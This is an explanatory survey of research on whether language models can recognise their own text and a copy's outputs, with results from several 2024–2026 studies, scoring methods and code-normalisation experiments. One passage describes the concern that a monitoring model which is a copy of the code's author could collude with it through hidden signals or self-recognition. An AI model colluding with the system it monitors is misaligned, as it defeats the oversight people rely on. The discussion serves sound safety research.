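# Whether learned AI systems can recognise their own outputs in other agents' actions

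## What does it mean to recognise one's own output in another agent's action?

Self-recognition in an AI system is the ability to tell its own outputs from those of other sources. Researchers study it mostly in language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. A related ability is matching another agent's action to one's own way of producing it, as when a dancer watches a step and knows how to perform it.

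Suppose a language model is working on a software project with several other AI agents and finds an unsigned message in their shared log: "The date parser fails on two-digit years. I added a check and a test. Please rerun the suite." The model could have written this itself, since in the same situation it would have used nearly the same wording, including the polite request at the end.

### Three questions about one message

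In *authorship recognition*, a model judges whether an output, such as a message, came from itself, perhaps in an earlier session, or from someone else. In *recognition of a copy*, it judges whether another agent runs the same trained model. The evidence for that need not be text, since an agent's moves in a game or its choice of tools could also indicate which model it runs. In *action matching*, the model works out how it would produce such an output itself, including which request would lead to it and what it would have checked first. This task is the same whoever performed the action.

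Each of these can go right while the others go wrong. Suppose the log shows an agent number beside every message and the model knows its own number. It then gets authorship right by reading a label, with no idea of how the message came about or which models run the other agents. (A robot could do something similar by noticing that a shape in a mirror moves exactly when it does, without being able to tell which joint commands produce the posture in the glass.)

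Suppose the message reports a test run at 14:02, when the model's own record shows it was busy elsewhere. If the style is distinctive enough, the model can conclude that a copy wrote the message. Going by style alone, it would have wrongly claimed the message as its own. A copy with better tools might also post a result that the model has no way of producing, but in recognisable phrasing, so the model can recognise a copy even where matching fails. And if a human engineer wrote the message, the model can still reproduce it word for word and list the steps that would lead to it, but doing so would not reveal that a human wrote it.

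Whether a model that recognises a copy's output has recognised its own depends on what counts as "self". *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes text from the same running instance, text from the same family of models, and AI-written text in general. Its tests show a model texts sampled from that model, in a fresh session, and count "mine" as the right answer. By this convention, a message from a copy is the model's own. Two copies with the same input draw their words from the same probabilities, so the wording cannot show which copy wrote the text.

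For some practical purposes the finer question does not matter. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) describe a worry about AI systems that check other AI systems' work. If the monitor is an instance of the model that wrote the code, it might collude with the writer, either through a hidden signal or by recognising the code as its own. For this, the monitor only needs to recognise the writer as a copy.

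### Why a shared code leaves the author open

Matching is easier if a system has a *shared representation*, an internal state that is active both when it produces an action and when it observes the same action. Psychologists have proposed that people have such representations. *Perspective taking in language* describes common coding theory, which holds that the codes for planned and perceived actions belong to one domain. The paper cites behavioural evidence that people are worse at perceiving a left-pointing arrow while they press a left-hand button, and that perceiving one action while planning an incompatible one affects how they carry out the plan. The best-known candidate for a shared representation in the brain is the mirror neuron, a cell that fires both when an animal acts and when it watches the same act.

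The more fully a code is shared between a system's own actions and those of others, the less it helps identify who acted. Suppose a unit in a network fires with probability 0.8 both when the system itself reaches for a cup and when someone else does. Observing that it fired multiplies the odds of "me" against "you" by 0.8/0.8 = 1, so the odds don't change. If the unit fired with probability 0.4 when someone else reached, the odds would double, but the code would be only partly shared. Information about who acted has to come from the part of the code that differs or from another source.

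*Beyond consciousness of external reality* reviews PET brain-imaging experiments and finds that performing an action and watching others act activate partly overlapping areas of the cortex. If people share representations of actions in this way, the paper argues, attributing an action to its agent is a separate problem, which a "who" system handles. Healthy people monitor action-related signals rather poorly and have difficulty recognising actions they produced themselves. Patients with delusions systematically misattribute actions.

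*Seeing the Dark* treats the brain as a system that predicts and explains its inputs. A creature that explains others' behaviour with the model it uses for its own must also infer which of them acted. *Agency, Simulation and Self-identification* gives the shared mechanism a larger role. It proposes that the nervous system simulates actions centrally, and that this simulation is the basis both for recognising an action and for attributing it to an agent. The two views are compatible only if the simulation of one's own act differs somewhere from the simulation of another's, because identical simulations could not be used to tell whose act it was.

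Another person's similar actions can also interfere with people's sense of authorship. In *Illusory agency attribution to others performing actions similar to one's own*, participants controlled a cursor that responded with a time lag. When another person performed similar actions at the same time, participants lost the feeling of control at shorter lags than when they acted alone.

### How a language model writes and reads

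A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. To read text from outside, the network computes the same kind of probabilities at each position, but the next token comes from the text instead of being drawn. The intermediate numbers that the network computes to get these probabilities are its *internal activations*, which researchers can record and alter.

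If the network is fixed, a language model's activations depend only on the sequence of tokens. If someone pastes into the model's turn exactly the words it would have sampled, its computation is the same as if it had sampled them, up to rounding in the hardware. The model can therefore judge authorship only from the sequence, using markers that show whose turn it is, records of earlier events, and how well the words fit what it would have written. The markers can mislead because a *prefill*, which is text that someone else has placed at the start of the model's turn, sits behind the same marker as the model's real output.

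Even these markers are lost between sessions. A model without memory of past sessions can recognise its old text only by regularities in the text itself. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of cognitive abilities in language models, includes this condition in its definition of self-recognition, which requires the model to recognise its own traces "without contextual memory".

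Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) suggest in *From Simulation to Enaction* that a model could recognise its own output from stylistic features of its writing and the character traits of its default persona. They also suggest that it could use a stored intention. While reading a request, the model may form an internal representation of what it will write about, and later compare the text with that representation. The representation does not survive across sessions, but a model that sees the original request again could in principle form it afresh. This is one reason why it matters whether a test shows the request along with the text.

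Training affects whether a model has any use for such cues. Developers first train a network to predict the next token of existing text, which produces a *base model*. Asvin G. and Lindsey point out that the network's predictions at this stage never affect what it sees next, because the next token always comes from the document. It therefore gains nothing from recognising its own text. On one view they discuss, a base model is a simulator that can continue any character's text but is not itself any of those characters.

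*Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant using examples, preferences or rewards. It typically adjusts only the assistant's side of the conversation, and often selects answers for quality rather than likelihood. A model trained this way could benefit from recognising when it is the one writing. For instance, it could concentrate its probabilities on fewer options to reduce the noise from random sampling. This incentive doesn't establish whether trained models do anything of the kind.

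The terms *on-policy* and *off-policy* come from reinforcement learning, where a *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. A language model's policy is its set of next-token probabilities. Text is on-policy if it was sampled from the model now reading it, and off-policy if it came from any other source. Asvin G. and Lindsey apply the distinction strictly, counting text as on-policy only in the context where the model produced it. For example, they count the opening "Haggis is" as on-policy after a request to describe haggis, because the model itself gave that answer. When they place the same words after a request to think of any food, they count them as off-policy, because the model did not produce them there.

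### Surprise and entropy

How well a text fits a model's expectations is something one can put a number on. The *surprise* of a token $w$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it:

$$S(w) = -\ln p(w)$$

*Entropy* is the average surprise that the model expects at the next position, and so a measure of its uncertainty there:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose that after "Please rerun the" a model gives "suite" a probability of 0.9 and "tests" 0.1. The surprise of "suite" is 0.11 nats and that of "tests" is 2.30 nats. The entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.33 nats. Two equally likely tokens would give an entropy of 0.69 nats.

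Surprise depends on which token appears, while entropy is fixed before any token appears. When a model reads its own samples, the average surprise matches the entropy, because entropy is the expected surprise of a token drawn from the model's distribution. With another writer's text, the two may differ. Someone who chose "tests" half the time would cause an average surprise of 1.20 nats, which is 0.88 more than the entropy. These differences add up over a long message, and a system that tracked them would have some evidence of who wrote it.

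This clue is not always reliable. Many applications draw tokens at a low "temperature", a setting that favours the likelier ones, so the text's average surprise is lower than the entropy. (At temperature zero the program always picks "suite", and the average surprise is 0.11.) A famous passage that the model has memorised is also unsurprising, although the model did not write it. And if two models have nearly the same probabilities, surprise will hardly separate their texts. St. Amand and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why models have difficulty telling each other's texts apart, because modern models share training data, architectures and training objectives.

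### Text and bodily movement

A language model reads and writes in one vocabulary. The token it emits is the same item as the token it finds in another agent's message, so it can copy an observed message without translating it. Copying is harder for animals, because an animal sends motor commands to its own muscles but sees another animal's movement as a changing pattern of light. Brass and Heyes (2005), in *Imitation*, discuss this as the correspondence problem. An observer sees the external effects of muscle activation but not the activation itself, so the problem is to explain how the observer's motor system selects the muscles that would produce the same movement. Vision helps with finger movements, because one's own moving hand looks much like someone else's, but people can't see their own smile without a mirror.

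The shared vocabulary solves only the problem of matching the words, though. Many different requests and lines of reasoning can end in "Please rerun the suite", so a model can repeat the sentence without identifying which of them led to it.

Animals seem to have an advantage over language models in recognising their own actions, because their movements come with extra signals. *Illusory agency attribution to others performing actions similar to one's own* names two that people compare with what they see: an internal copy of the motor command, and proprioception, the felt position of the body. An observer gets neither signal from someone else's movement. A language model, however, receives its own tokens through the same channel as everyone else's.

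### Scoring a test of authorship

Researchers use two main tests of whether a language model can recognise its own text. In a *pairwise* test, the model is given two texts and must pick the one it wrote. If the order is random, a model that always picks the first text scores 50%. In an *individual* test, the model is given one text and must say whether it wrote it. The raw percentage of correct answers can be misleading in this second test.

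Barkhordar and Thapa ran individual tests on computer code. Each model saw all of its own solutions together with all the solutions of two other models, so that about a third of the items were its own. A model that always answers "no" is right on the other two thirds, and so scores 66.7% without looking at the code. *Balanced accuracy* removes this advantage by averaging the success rates on one's own texts and on those of others:

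$$BA = \frac{a_{\text{own}} + a_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

Here $a_{\text{own}}$ is the share of the model's own texts that it labels as its own, and $a_{\text{other}}$ is the share of other models' texts that it labels as not its own.

The model that always answers "no" scores 0% on its own texts and 100% on the others, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. Always answering "yes" gives a plain accuracy of 33.3% and a balanced accuracy of 50%. St. Amand and colleagues use the same weighting in their individual tests, although half of the texts in those tests are the model's own and the model is told so in advance.

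Accuracy and balanced accuracy can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose a model wrote 100 of 300 programs, and it labels 40 of those 100 and 60 of the other 200 as its own. It gets 40 + 140 = 180 programs right, so its accuracy is 60%, below the 67% it would get by always answering "no". But its balanced accuracy is the average of 40% and 70%, or 55%, above the 50% for always answering "no", because it labels its own programs as its own somewhat more often than it does other models' programs. The model may have picked up its own style, or its programs may just be longer, and balanced accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations.

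## Can language models tell their own text from text by others?

Researchers reported conflicting results in 2024. One group reported that GPT-4 could pick out its own news summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Another tested ten models and found no consistent self-recognition in any of them. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in their test designs.

### The 2024 results

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, took 1,000 news articles from each of two datasets that include a human-written summary of every article. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise the same articles. To remove some giveaways, they adjusted the punctuation and initial capitals of the models' summaries to match the human ones.

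In their pairwise test, the researchers paired each model's own summary with one by another model or a human. They scored each answer by how much probability the model gave to the right option relative to the wrong one. They had to average the scores over both orders of the pair because the models often answered by position. Across this test and a similar one about quality, swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5's 58% and Llama 2's 89%.

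GPT-4 reached its 73.5% against the other two models and humans together, without any training for the task. The other two models also scored above 50%, but human summaries were the easiest for all three to tell from their own. Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 had trouble with GPT-4's. (An earlier test that Panickssery and colleagues cite had gone the other way. With pairs of ten-sentence fables, GPT-4 scored below 50% and GPT-3.5 did better.)

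Scores fell in the individual test. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to label every text as their own, while GPT-4 labelled almost none that way, even among its own summaries. GPT-4 was still the only model with non-trivial accuracy. This was possible because Panickssery and colleagues scored the test by comparing a model's confidence on two texts. For example, if GPT-4 gives "yes" a probability of 4% for its own summary and 2% for Llama 2's, it would answer "no" both times, but its score for the pair would be 0.04/(0.04 + 0.02), or 67%.

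Laine and colleagues also compared model text with human text, in the authorship task of their Situational Awareness Dataset (2024). A model continues a text from its first 128 characters, and the researchers pair its continuation with the original human one. In one version of the task, the model is given a pair labelled Entity 1 and Entity 2 and must identify which entity it is. In the other, it is given a labelled pair and must assign two new texts to the same two entities. The second version only requires matching styles across the pairs, so a model could solve it without identifying which entity it is. According to St. Amand and colleagues, several models beat chance on the task.

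Li and colleagues adopted the task for AwarenessBench in 2026, testing 18 newer models on 600 questions. Guessing gives 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than that, and was the only model to score above 50 on every function in the benchmark. Three people who tried the task in a pilot got everything right.

Success is hard to interpret when a model has to tell its own text from a human's, because it can succeed by choosing the text that reads more like AI writing. The same method would pick out another AI's text equally well.

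*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by comparing ten language models only with one another. Borrowing the idea of a security question, it had each model write 500 questions whose answers should help the model tell whether a response came from another instance of itself or from a different model. Some questions called for arbitrary choices, such as picking an entity and describing three unique attributes of it, which a model that knew its own habits might be able to predict. Others tested a skill, such as counting the letter "e" in a sentence.

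All ten models then answered a sample of the questions without being told what they were for. The researchers discarded answers that named a model or company. They showed each model a question with two, three or five of the remaining answers and asked it to pick the one it had written. Each model made over 45,000 choices.

To put the three versions on one scale, Davidson and colleagues assumed that a model gives each answer a hidden score and picks the highest. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for other models' answers and on $X$ for its own. With two answers, the probability of picking the right one is then

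$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{X}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $X = 1$, the model is right 76% of the time with two answers and about 49% of the time with five, so these two percentages indicate the same ability. For many of the models, the three versions gave similar results after this conversion.

Some models scored above 50% and others well below. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model that couldn't tell the answers apart would score about 50%, so GPT-3.5's choices did depend on some difference between them, but it usually identified the other model's answer as its own.

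The models also roughly agreed on whose answers to pick, and their ranking resembled public leaderboards, with GPT-4 as the main exception. When Davidson and colleagues asked the models which answer they preferred, rather than which one they had written, the overall pattern stayed the same. The researchers concluded that the models were picking the answer they judged best. St. Amand and colleagues use the term *quality heuristic* for claiming authorship of whichever text looks better.

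Davidson and colleagues conjecture that the heuristic comes from post-training. Developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, so a model may treat a good answer as one it would have given. Different companies' raters probably like similar things, which would explain why the models agreed on the ranking.

Some models also had habits that made their answers recognisable. Llama 3 70B often opened by complimenting the user or expressing excitement, and Claude 3 Opus often refused a request before complying. With answers limited to 100 words, Llama 3 70B picked its own answer 67% of the time when it had neither feature, 80% when it opened with a compliment or excitement, and 88% when it contained a refusal. The corresponding figures for Claude 3 Opus were 62%, 82% and 75%. Both models were above chance even on answers with neither feature, but the quality heuristic could explain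 that too, because stronger models generally preferred their own answers.

### Naming the author among ten models

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) addressed this disagreement in *Know Thyself?* by testing ten newer models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, from prompts for creative writing, technical explanations and opinion essays. Every model then classified each text as its own or not, and separately picked the text's author from a list of the ten models.

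When picking the author from the list, the models were right 10.3% of the time for one text length and 10.9% for the other, compared with 10% for blind guessing. Their guesses heavily favoured GPT and Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts but received 94.0% of the guesses for the short texts and 97.7% for the long ones. Only five models ever named themselves for the short texts, and four for the long ones. GPT-4.1 always identified itself as the author, but this is weak evidence that it recognised its own text, since the other models also named GPT-4.1 far too often.

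In their written reasoning, the models often associated high-quality text with GPT and Claude, which they treated as the top models. This seems related to the quality heuristic. A model may label good text as its own when the only options are "mine" and "not mine", but attribute it to the most famous model when choosing from a list of names.

Choosing from the list also requires a model to identify itself by name. In one case, GPT-5 ruled out "gpt-5" on the grounds that this model did not exist yet. This gap can't explain all the failures, though, since Bai and colleagues found that most models could identify the family they belonged to.

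The yes-or-no results are hard to interpret. On average, the models were right 82.1% of the time for short texts and 72.3% for long ones, below the 90% a model would get by always answering "no". Most of the models usually answered "no", and GPT-5 wrote in its reasoning at one point that claiming authorship without certainty wasn't a good idea. Bai and colleagues interpret these results as a consistent failure of self-recognition.

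But a model can have an accuracy below 90% and a balanced accuracy above 50%, which is consistent with some recognition. If a model labelled as its own 40 of the 100 texts it wrote and 180 of the 900 written by others, its accuracy would be 76% and its balanced accuracy 60%. Most of the texts it labelled as its own would be by others, because there are nine times as many of those.

Bai and colleagues also report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's authorship claims that are correct with the share of its own texts that it identifies. No model reached 30%. The model in the example would score 25%, so these low scores don't rule out weak recognition either. But they mean that a model's claim to have written a text was poor evidence that it had.

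Zhu, Bassman and colleagues, in *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, tested models under easier conditions. A model wrote a story, the same or another model changed part of it, and the first model had to find the changed part. Across 36,000 stories and six frontier models, accuracy was consistently above chance but depended heavily on which model wrote the story and which changed it. Accuracy fell as the stories got longer, and changes near the beginning or end were the hardest to find.

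In this task, the unchanged part of the story is a sample of the model's own style. The model therefore only has to detect where the style changes, which a careful reader who had written none of the story might also do. Showing that authorship helps would require comparing each model's accuracy on its own stories with its accuracy on other models' stories.

### The same models in different tests

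St. Amand and colleagues argue that the earlier studies disagree because they measured different things. To show this, they ran several tests on the same 21 models, which came from seven companies and were released no later than 2025. Three models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 24 evaluators. The models responded to 250 prompts from four domains: summaries of how-to articles, ordinary chatbot requests, sensitive questions (such as how to fake a bank statement) and programming tasks.

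Each evaluator then took pairwise and individual tests. The researchers also varied where the text appeared. In the user-turn version, one user message contained the original request, the text to judge and the question about authorship, so the model received the text as outside material. In the assistant-turn version, the text was prefilled in the model's own turn, where its reply to the request would normally be. The next user message told the model that another model's text might have replaced its reply or, in pairwise tests, that it had replaced one of its two replies. Thirteen evaluators took all the versions.

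Median accuracy was higher in pairwise tests than in individual ones. It was also higher when the text appeared in the user's turn than in the assistant's, so models did not benefit from having the text where their own output usually appears. The conditions with higher medians also had a wider spread, with more very good and very bad scores.

In pairwise tests in the user's turn, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were right about 80% of the time or more in all four domains, and Qwen 3.0 80B reached about 95% on summaries. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored significantly below 50% in several domains. In individual tests, most models' accuracy moved towards 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to eighth, and Qwen 3.0 80B from third to twelfth. Claude Opus 4.1 still did well in every domain except programming, and GPT-4.1 did well in all four.

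St. Amand and colleagues suggest that pairs are easier because the model has about twice as much text to work with and can compare the two responses directly. For example, it is easier to see which of two answers is wordier than to judge whether a single answer is wordy by one's own standards.

No domain was easiest for every model. Reasoning models mostly did best on the sensitive questions, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite scored below chance on them. GPT-OSS 120B refused to answer most of these questions. Its refusals seem to have helped it recognise its responses in the individual test, but it used this clue much less in the pairwise test. Claude Opus 4.1 was much worse at recognising its own code when it reasoned first than when it answered directly. A high score in one domain is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will do in another.

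These differences help explain the earlier results. GPT-4's 73.5% came from pairwise tests against text by humans and two weaker models. Davidson and colleagues also used pairwise tests, but their weaker models had to compare their own answers with those of stronger models. Bai and colleagues showed models one text at a time. The explanation is incomplete because St. Amand and colleagues used no human-written text, so their results don't show how much comparisons with human text raised the 2024 scores.

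### Evidence for the quality heuristic

If models identify the better text as their own, their accuracy should depend on how good their rival is. St. Amand and colleagues measured this with ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. The ratings use the Elo scale from chess, on which a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their comparisons.

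In all four versions of the test, an evaluator's accuracy rose with its Elo lead over the model that wrote the competing text. In pairwise tests in the user's turn, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 Elo points. The lead accounted for 23% to 34% of the variation in accuracy within each evaluator and domain (R² of 0.23 to 0.34).

Evaluators' accuracy fell below 50% against stronger generators, which means they systematically preferred the stronger model's text, as the quality heuristic predicts. A simpler explanation might be that weak models write in a noticeably different way, which makes their text easier to reject. But that would not explain the scores below 50%, because difficulty in telling two texts apart only lowers accuracy to 50%.

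Models also tend to claim an excellent answer by someone else when they see it on its own. Accuracy rose by only 5 or 6 points per 100 Elo points in individual tests, but half of each score comes from the evaluator's own texts, which do not change with the rival. Only the other half can depend on the rival's strength. Doubling the figures to correct for this gives 12 points in the user's turn and 10 in the assistant's, against 15 and 9 in pairwise tests.

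For their second piece of evidence, St. Amand and colleagues repeated the user-turn tests with nearly the same wording, but asked which response was better, or whether a single response met the model's own standards. In pairwise tests, the models that recognised their own text most often also preferred it most often, with an R² between 0.61 and 0.89 depending on the domain. In individual tests, R² ranged from 0.04 to 0.75, partly because scores that are all close to 50% leave little variation to correlate.

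A correlation between recognition and preference has two possible explanations. Models may claim text as their own because they like it, or they may like text because they recognise it as their own, which is called self-preference. The first explanation fits better for models that score below 50% on recognition, because a model that recognised and favoured its own text would not keep choosing its rival's. For strong models, the correlation can't distinguish between the explanations, because both predict that these models will claim their own text and rate it higher.

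### What remains when the ratings are equal

The Elo lead leaves at least two thirds of the variation unexplained. To see whether any of the rest is recognition, St. Amand and colleagues estimated how each evaluator would do against a generator with the same rating as itself. They fitted the line

$$y = \beta x + \alpha$$

where $y$ is accuracy and $x$ is the Elo lead. The slope $\beta$ is the same for all evaluators within one version of the test, but each evaluator has its own intercept $\alpha$, its fitted accuracy when $x = 0$. (The fit also gives each domain its own intercept, and the researchers average these for each evaluator.) Suppose an evaluator is right 70% of the time against rivals that are on average 60 points weaker. At 15 percentage points per 100 Elo points, its lead accounts for 9 points, which leaves an intercept of 61%. If models had only the quality heuristic, and the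 ratings captured quality perfectly, the intercept would be 50%.

| Version of the test | Gain in accuracy per 100 Elo points | Mean accuracy at equal rating | Evaluators above 50% | Evaluators whose whole 95% interval is above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, user's turn | 15 points | 59.9% | 21 of 23 | 17 |
| Individual, user's turn | 6 points | 54.0% | 19 of 23 | 19 |
| Pairwise, assistant's turn | 9 points | 59.8% | 12 of 12 | 9 |
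| Individual, assistant's turn | 5 points | 51.6% | 8 of 12 | 8 |

(One model has no Arena rating, so these counts leave it out.)

Most evaluators are above chance at equal rating, but the size of the effect varies a lot. In pairwise tests in the user's turn, the estimates range from 44.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to 78.4% for Qwen 3.0 80B without reasoning. When evaluators must decide whether they wrote a single text in the assistant's turn, with nothing to compare it to, all twelve are close to chance, within 5 percentage points of 50%.

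Some of the individual estimates are shaky. For example, the estimate for Llama 3.1 8B in the pairwise user-turn test is 64.3%, although the model scored below 50% in several domains. Its Elo rating is 1211 and the next-lowest in the study is 1293, so it was never compared with a rated model of similar strength. Its estimate comes from extending the fitted line beyond the data, using a slope based on all the evaluators. The 95% intervals are also too narrow, as St. Amand and colleagues acknowledge, because their method treats an evaluator's results as independent observations even though the same generators recur across evaluators.

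A more direct check uses only pairs of models within 20 Elo points of each other. Some evaluators still scored above chance, with Qwen 3.0 80B and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the best in pairwise tests. But there were few such pairs, and many consisted of models from the same developer, which may resemble each other in ways that make recognition easier or harder. St. Amand and colleagues call these results preliminary.

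Equal Elo ratings also don't guarantee equally good texts. Arena ratings come from votes on all kinds of requests, and two models with the same rating may differ in how well they summarise or write code. Such differences alone would be unlikely to put 21 of 23 evaluators above 50%, because they should raise some evaluators' scores and lower others'. If one of two equally rated models writes better summaries, for example, the quality heuristic helps that model and hurts the other.

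A more serious problem is that the ratings reflect people's preferences, while a model judges text by its own. Post-training shapes both what a model writes and what it rates highly. If a model's answers fit its preferences slightly better than another model's equally rated answers do, it will tend to prefer its own text and identify it as its own for that reason. Nearly every evaluator would then score above 50%, as St. Amand and colleagues found, even if none recognised its own writing.

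They could test this with data they already have, by estimating how often each model prefers its own text at equal ratings. If the models prefer their own text as often as they recognise it, preference could account for the whole effect. If they recognise it clearly more often, they are using something else as well. That may be a clue such as length, which the study did not control for, rather than a sense of authorship. Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama 3 8B became worse at picking out its own text when the texts had similar lengths. The intercepts are good evidence that a gap in general ability doesn't explain all of the models' success, but weaker evidence that the models recognise their own writing.

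## When models fail to recognise their own output, is the information missing?

A model may fail to recognise its own text because the text carries no traces of its author, or because the model doesn't use the traces that are there. One way to find out is to train a simple classifier on examples of such text labelled by author. If the classifier can correctly attribute texts it wasn't trained on, the information is in the text, and the model's failure has some other cause.

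Barkhordar and Thapa made this comparison for Python code. Five models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast) solved short programming problems from three benchmarks. The models then judged authorship without seeing labelled examples of their own code.

### Claiming the longer program

In the individual tests, balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58% in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Only two results, both Grok's, stayed significant after correction for multiple tests. In the better of the two, Grok attributed 89% of its own solutions to itself, but also 72% of other models'. GPT-5 was given 1,668 solutions and attributed none of them to itself.

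The pairwise results were much further from 50%, in both directions. GPT-5 picked its own solution over Grok's 81.9% of the time. Claude Haiku scored 83.9% against DeepSeek but 31.5% against GPT-5, and DeepSeek scored about 30% against each of its three opponents.

Barkhordar and Thapa compared these scores with rules that need no language model. GPT-5's solutions averaged 18 lines and Grok's 7, so choosing the longer solution identifies GPT-5's code in 97.5% of these pairs. GPT-5 would have scored higher by picking the solution with more characters. Across all 14 pairings, accuracy correlated at r = 0.93 with how often the evaluator's own solution was the longer one.

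In their individual choices, evaluators also seem to apply the quality heuristic to code, claiming the longer and better documented program. In 12 of the 14 pairings, they picked the longer solution most of the time, regardless of who wrote it. The two exceptions were GPT-5 against Claude Haiku and against Gemini, which both document their code as GPT-5 does. GPT-5 seems to look for a *docstring*, a quoted description at the top of a function. In pairs with Grok where only one solution had a docstring, GPT-5 chose that solution 85% of the time.

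### The right distinction with the wrong name

In another test by Barkhordar and Thapa, a model saw two solutions and had to decide which one a named model had written. They found a flaw in their first version. They had shuffled the order of the solutions, but the names in the prompt moved with them, so the first name always belonged to the model that wrote Solution A. The judges scored between 86% and 99% in eight of ten runs, and 20% and 31% in the other two, as if they had used the same clue backwards. The researchers discarded the flawed runs and shuffled the names separately. The best score was then 82% for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, the pair used in most of the flawed runs.

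The corrected test also produced some scores far below 50%. When GPT-5.3-Codex had to pick out Claude Opus 4.6's solution from pairs where the other solution was by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it was right 7.8% of the time. To score that low, it must have told the two styles apart but attributed each to the wrong model.

Barkhordar and Thapa offer two explanations for the judge's errors. Claude Haiku put docstrings in 98% of its solutions, so the judge may have expected the same of every Claude model, but Opus almost never wrote them here. Alternatively, the judge may have attributed the more polished solution to the model it took to be stronger. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. In both cases, the judge used a real difference between the models' solutions but matched the styles to the wrong models. A model judging its own work can make the same mistake if it is wrong about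 how it writes.

### What is left after normalisation

To see how much the judges depended on surface style, the researchers *normalised* the code, rewriting every program by fixed rules so that it looked different but did the same thing. Here is a made-up function before normalisation:

```python
def count_even(numbers: list[int]) -> int:
    """Return how many of the numbers are even."""
    total = 0
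    for number in numbers:
        # no remainder means even
        if number % 2 == 0:
            total += 1
    return total
```

The rules first delete the docstring and the comment. They then remove the type hints, the notes `list[int]` and `int` that state what kind of data goes in and out. Next they rename the parameter and the local variables to `v0`, `v1` and so on. Finally, they convert the program into a tree of its operations and print it again from the tree, which gives every program the same spacing and layout:

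```python
def count_even(v0):
    v1 = 0
    for v2 in v0:
        if v2 % 2 == 0:
            v1 += 1
    return v1
```

The function keeps its name because the benchmark's tests call it. Imported names and text inside the program, such as error messages, also stay unchanged. For all five models, the same solutions passed the tests as before.

Normalisation also preserves the program's structure, including choices another model might have made differently, such as solving this problem in a single line or first checking whether the list was empty.

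Barkhordar and Thapa repeated twelve of their tests, four on self-recognition and eight on naming another author, using normalised code. Ten results fell between 44% and 58%, none significantly different from chance. GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell from 81.9% to 45.2%. DeepSeek, which had often mistaken GPT-5's code for its own, rose from 30.5% to 56.5%. The other two results stayed below chance, apparently because the judges still chose by length. Claude Haiku, for example, scored 35.3% against GPT-5. It chose the longer program in 64.5% of the pairs, although its own was longer in only 16%.

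For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier on the same programs. It counts sequences of two to five characters and learns how strongly each sequence points to one model or the other. To keep it from memorising solutions, they tested it only on programming tasks it hadn't seen in training. It chose correctly in 74% to 100% of the original pairs, depending on the two models. After normalisation, it scored 93% to 96% on pairs that included GPT-5 and 58% to 83% on the rest. In GPT-5's pairs with Grok, where GPT-5 itself performed at chance, the classifier was right 93.9% of the time.

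So the information was there in most pairs and the models didn't use it. But the comparison favours the classifier, which was trained on many labelled programs by each author, while the models had only what they had already learned about their own style. Code full of names like `v0` may also look unlike anything a model would write, so a model could fail to recognise its own code even if it had learned its own style well. The tests can't rule out weak recognition, since some of the 95% intervals reach 14 percentage points from chance. GPT-5 was the only flagship model among the five, and stronger models might do better.

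### Does an author's style last?

The classifier's task was easy in one respect, because its training and test programs came from the same models under the same instructions. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well attribution works when the conditions change in *Who's Behind the Text?*. They collected English texts of roughly 90 to 220 words from five model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama.

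The method, ATLAS, starts from a pretrained language model and adds a small set of extra weights for each model family, trained to predict that family's text. To attribute a new text, it compares the probability of each token under the five sets of weights and caps every ratio at 1. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.2 with the GPT weights and 0.1 with the Claude weights, the GPT-to-Claude ratio is reduced from 2 to 1, while the Claude-to-GPT ratio stays at 0.5. ATLAS then attributes the text to the family with the highest average over all tokens. The cap stops a few very unusual tokens from deciding the result, and it raised accuracy on new model versions by about 4.6 percentage points.

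ATLAS learned from news, Wikipedia, academic and product-review texts written by the oldest of four versions in each model family. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Texts to attribute | Accuracy of ATLAS |
|---|---|
| Same kinds of text, same model versions | 99.7% |
| New kinds of text, written with a persona in the prompt | 98.0% |
| Same kinds of text, newer model versions | 84.3% |
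| New kinds of text with a persona, newer model versions | 74.3% |

Changing only the prompt and the kind of text made little difference, while a new model version led to a drop of about 15 percentage points. This is a problem for self-recognition because a model's pretraining text can include its predecessors' writing but not its own. Anything it learns there about how "Claude" or "GPT" writes may be out of date. For example, the belief that Claude writes docstrings would be outdated for Opus 4.6.

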